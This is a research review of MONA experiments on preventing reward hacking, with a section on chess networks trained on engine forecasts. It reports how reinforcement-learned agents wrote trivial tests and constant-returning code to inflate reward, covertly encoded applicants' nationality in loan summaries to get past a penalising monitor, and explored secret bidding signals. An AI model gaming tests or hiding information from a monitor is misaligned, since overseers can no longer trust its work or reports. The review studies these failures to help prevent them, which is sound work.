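Farquhar and colleagues could compute exact forecasts only because they had written down the intended reward. A designer who can do this has little need for MONA, because they can train the agent directly on that reward. Heath therefore replaced the exact forecasts with learned ones.

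Heath trained two simple classifiers on actions sampled from recorded episodes. One predicts the probability that the episode will end as intended, and the other the probability that it will end in a hack. The difference between the two replaces the reward. These forecasts are about intended outcomes because the labels distinguish the two endings, which requires someone who can recognize a hack after it has happened. The continuation policy for the forecasts is whichever policy produced the recorded episodes.

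In the best run with learned forecasts, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact forecasts. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for 50 steps without success.

The agents may have failed because they had too little training, rather than because their foresight was weak. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million for the agents in the table above. The best run had 1,536 steps, enough for only about 31 full-length episodes. An agent might well fail after so little practice even if its forecasts were exact. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety because, as Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most settings also had only one run.

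Two further runs would help separate the explanations. One would train on exact forecasts for 1,536 steps, to show how much of the shortfall comes from short training. The other would train on the learned forecasts for a million steps, to show whether the agent becomes competent, starts to hack, or does neither.

### A rating that did not predict the measured reward

In MONA's test-writing task, the agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. A frozen copy of the model rates the agent's ten tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, and the score for the agent's code is mainly the share of those tests it passes. Farquhar and colleagues used separate tests that the agent did not see to measure whether the code really solves the problem.

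Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same ratings and scores, and differed only in whether the score for the code also reinforced the choice of tests. Across ten random seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning got more measured reward, but MONA produced code that did better on the held-out tests.

In the transcripts, after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had to write a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, each with the list 1 to 5 already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent wrote programs that always returned the same constant.

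The agent gave up little reward for this hack, because the test rating counts one tenth as much as the score for the code. If the agent writes worse tests and the rating falls by 0.5, it loses 0.05 but gains 0.1 for each additional test that its code passes. Under MONA, the weight doesn't affect the choice of tests, because the rating is the only reward the agent can gain at that step.

The rating was a poor forecast of measured reward. An accurate forecast would have ranked trivial tests highest, because they are the easiest to pass, and a one-step agent would have learned the hack from it. The rating was also an incomplete forecast of intended value, because the instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests should cover. It was still good enough, because it did not favour trivial tests over thorough ones.

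MONA co-author David Lindner told Filan that the frozen model probably gave some credit for more comprehensive tests, although its instructions covered only correctness. The team did not run the experiment with a rating of correctness alone, so the result does not show what happens when trivial and thorough tests get the same rating.

The agent's starting point was also artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected what the agent tried during training.

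### A forecast that was accurate for the wrong value

In the loan task, the agent decides on each application from its own summary and earns 1 if the decision matches the recorded answer and −1 otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that the applicant's income and expenses predict the recorded answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

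A frozen model penalizes summaries that mention or hint at nationality. Agents trained with either method soon avoided almost all of this penalty. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the recorded answer. This sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but not the MONA agent's. In one pair of summaries, the ordinary agent described the same income and expenses more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

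The penalty contributed little. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the summary without mentioning it openly. They think the model tended not to mention nationality before training. The MONA agent's good behaviour in this task may therefore come more from the model's existing tendencies than from the foresight in the approval.

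The approval clearly mattered in the version described earlier, where the approval was the score for a frozen model's decision and hacking returned. On average, this score equals the summary's action value when the frozen model makes the decision. The forecast therefore had no systematic error and the policy improvement theorem applied, but the policy improved measured reward by making better use of nationality.

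A further test suggests that this kind of hack is the easiest to find. Farquhar and colleagues gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a frozen model during training and compared its decisions with the agent's own. At first the frozen model earned almost as much as the agent, so the early hints worked on a reader with no special training. Later the gap widened as the agent learned hints that it could read better than the frozen model could. One step of improvement over the frozen model can produce the early hack, but the later one requires the two steps to adapt to each other.

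Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction task, but it did not show a difference between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and ordinary reinforcement learning should have taught them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents trained this way did explore secret signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one, but they eventually bid up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the complicated training set-up. A method that removes the incentive for a hack shows no benefit if ordinary training fails to find the hack.

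### Greedy play on predicted chess values

Forecast error is measurable in chess because a strong engine can evaluate any move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) took positions from 10 million online games and used the engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced about 15 billion action values, each an estimated chance of winning, which the paper used to train neural networks to predict the value of a move. Each network plays the legal move with the highest predicted value, without searching ahead, so it is a greedy policy over Q̂.

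Ruoss and colleagues compared the networks with the engine in a tournament and on 10,000 chess puzzles:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The larger networks also predicted the engine's values more accurately in new positions, so accuracy and playing strength rose together. The largest network is still rated about 400 points below the engine that supplied its forecasts. On the usual rating scale, the engine would score about 91% against the network.

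On the website Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2,299 against other programs and 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people tend to resign lost games, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups may not be comparable.

How often a network finds the engine's favourite move says surprisingly little about how well it plays. For a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained 9-million-parameter networks on one million games, each with a different target:

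| The network predicts | Engine's best move found | Puzzles solved | Relative rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 63.0% | 83.3% | +492 |
| State values | 58.5% | 77.5% | +257 |
| The best move only | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 |

The last two networks had almost the same amount of training data and agreed with the engine's first choice almost equally often. Yet the one that predicted state values was 257 points stronger than the imitator, enough to score about 81% against it. Its mistakes must have been less serious on average. The network that predicted action values had about 30 times as much data. With equal amounts of data, its advantage over the state-value network disappeared, but both were still about 250 points stronger than the imitator.

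Even the best of these networks ranked all legal moves quite differently from the engine. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.259, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most moves in a position are bad, and the order of the bad moves does not affect a greedy player. Ruoss and colleagues do not report these accuracy figures for their largest network, so its rating cannot be compared with its forecast error.

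Stockfish's errors seem to have mattered less than the networks' errors in copying it. When the engine spent ten times as long on each move, a small network's puzzle score went from 84.0% to 83.3%. The better overseer brought no clear benefit because the small network could not reproduce the improvement.

None of these networks beat Stockfish, and there is little reason to expect one step of policy improvement to produce one that does. Stockfish evaluates every move before playing one, so it already plays the moves it rates highest. The chess results show how much forecast errors weaken play, but not how much an agent can gain from an overseer who judges actions better than they choose them. Training a Go program on an amateur's value function, as Filan proposes, would test for that gain.

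Greedy play also caused a problem in positions that were almost won. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced win a value of 100%, however many moves it took. In one game, the network could force checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to checkmate in five. The 100% forecast is correct for both moves if the player goes on to finish the game. But the network chooses each move afresh and may switch between winning plans without completing any. Its input also leaves out the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

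This resembles the one-state task in which the agent always leaves the work to its successor. To prevent it on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five had predicted values above 99%. The network's published Lichess rating therefore includes some help from Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learn by playing against themselves. Both played considerably better when they searched ahead than when they chose whichever move their value networks rated highest. Searching 400 simulated continuations per move raised AlphaZero's tournament rating from 1,992 to 2,470 and Leela Chess Zero's from 2,418 to 2,858. The search also uses a second network that suggests moves, so looking further ahead may not account for the whole gain.

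Later networks play stronger chess without search, but they are not trained on an engine's forecasts in this way. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks from the Leela project that were designed for playing strength rather than to copy an engine. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks outperform their own at a similar size while using less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100.

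### Language models trained on chess forecasts

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' networks to oversee a language model. The language model reads a description of a chess position and a list of the legal moves, reasons in writing and names a move. Its reward is the network's predicted chance of winning after that move, plus small amounts for correct formatting and for writing in English. Each position is a separate training example, so a move gets no credit for later rewards. The set-up is close to MONA with a learned forecast and no immediate reward from the game.

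Hwang and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 19,000 positions. They compared using forecasts as rewards with giving a reward of 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The forecasts generally worked better, and two of the three models learned nothing useful from the all-or-nothing reward. Even if a weak model never finds the best move, a forecast can reward it for choosing a decent move over a terrible one.

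All the models nevertheless levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved. The network that scored their moves solves 95.4% by playing greedily on its own forecasts. The two results may come from different test puzzles, but forecast error could hardly explain a difference this large. The models fell far short of maximizing the forecasts they had, which is the kind of loss δ represents in the bounds.

Hwang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of basic chess knowledge. Before training, none of the models could give the correct position after a short sequence of moves in any test case. The best model chose the better of two moves 53.7% of the time, barely more than chance. Training two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning made their explanations more thorough but did not raise the plateau. All three models are small and date from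 2024, so the results do not show how well a current model would learn from the same forecasts.

*ChessArena* (2025) describes a different reward for a language model, based on the rank of its move among the legal moves. With 30 legal moves, choosing the second-best instead of the best always lowers the reward by 1/30, whether the mistake is harmless or loses the game. A model that maximized this reward perfectly would still play the best move. But if a model often makes mistakes, the ranks don't show which ones matter most.

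Hwang and colleagues used one network for all their forecasts, so they did not measure how forecast error affects a language model's play. Repeating the training with Ruoss and colleagues' three networks would vary the error while keeping the task the same. The language model would first need to know enough chess to follow the better forecasts.
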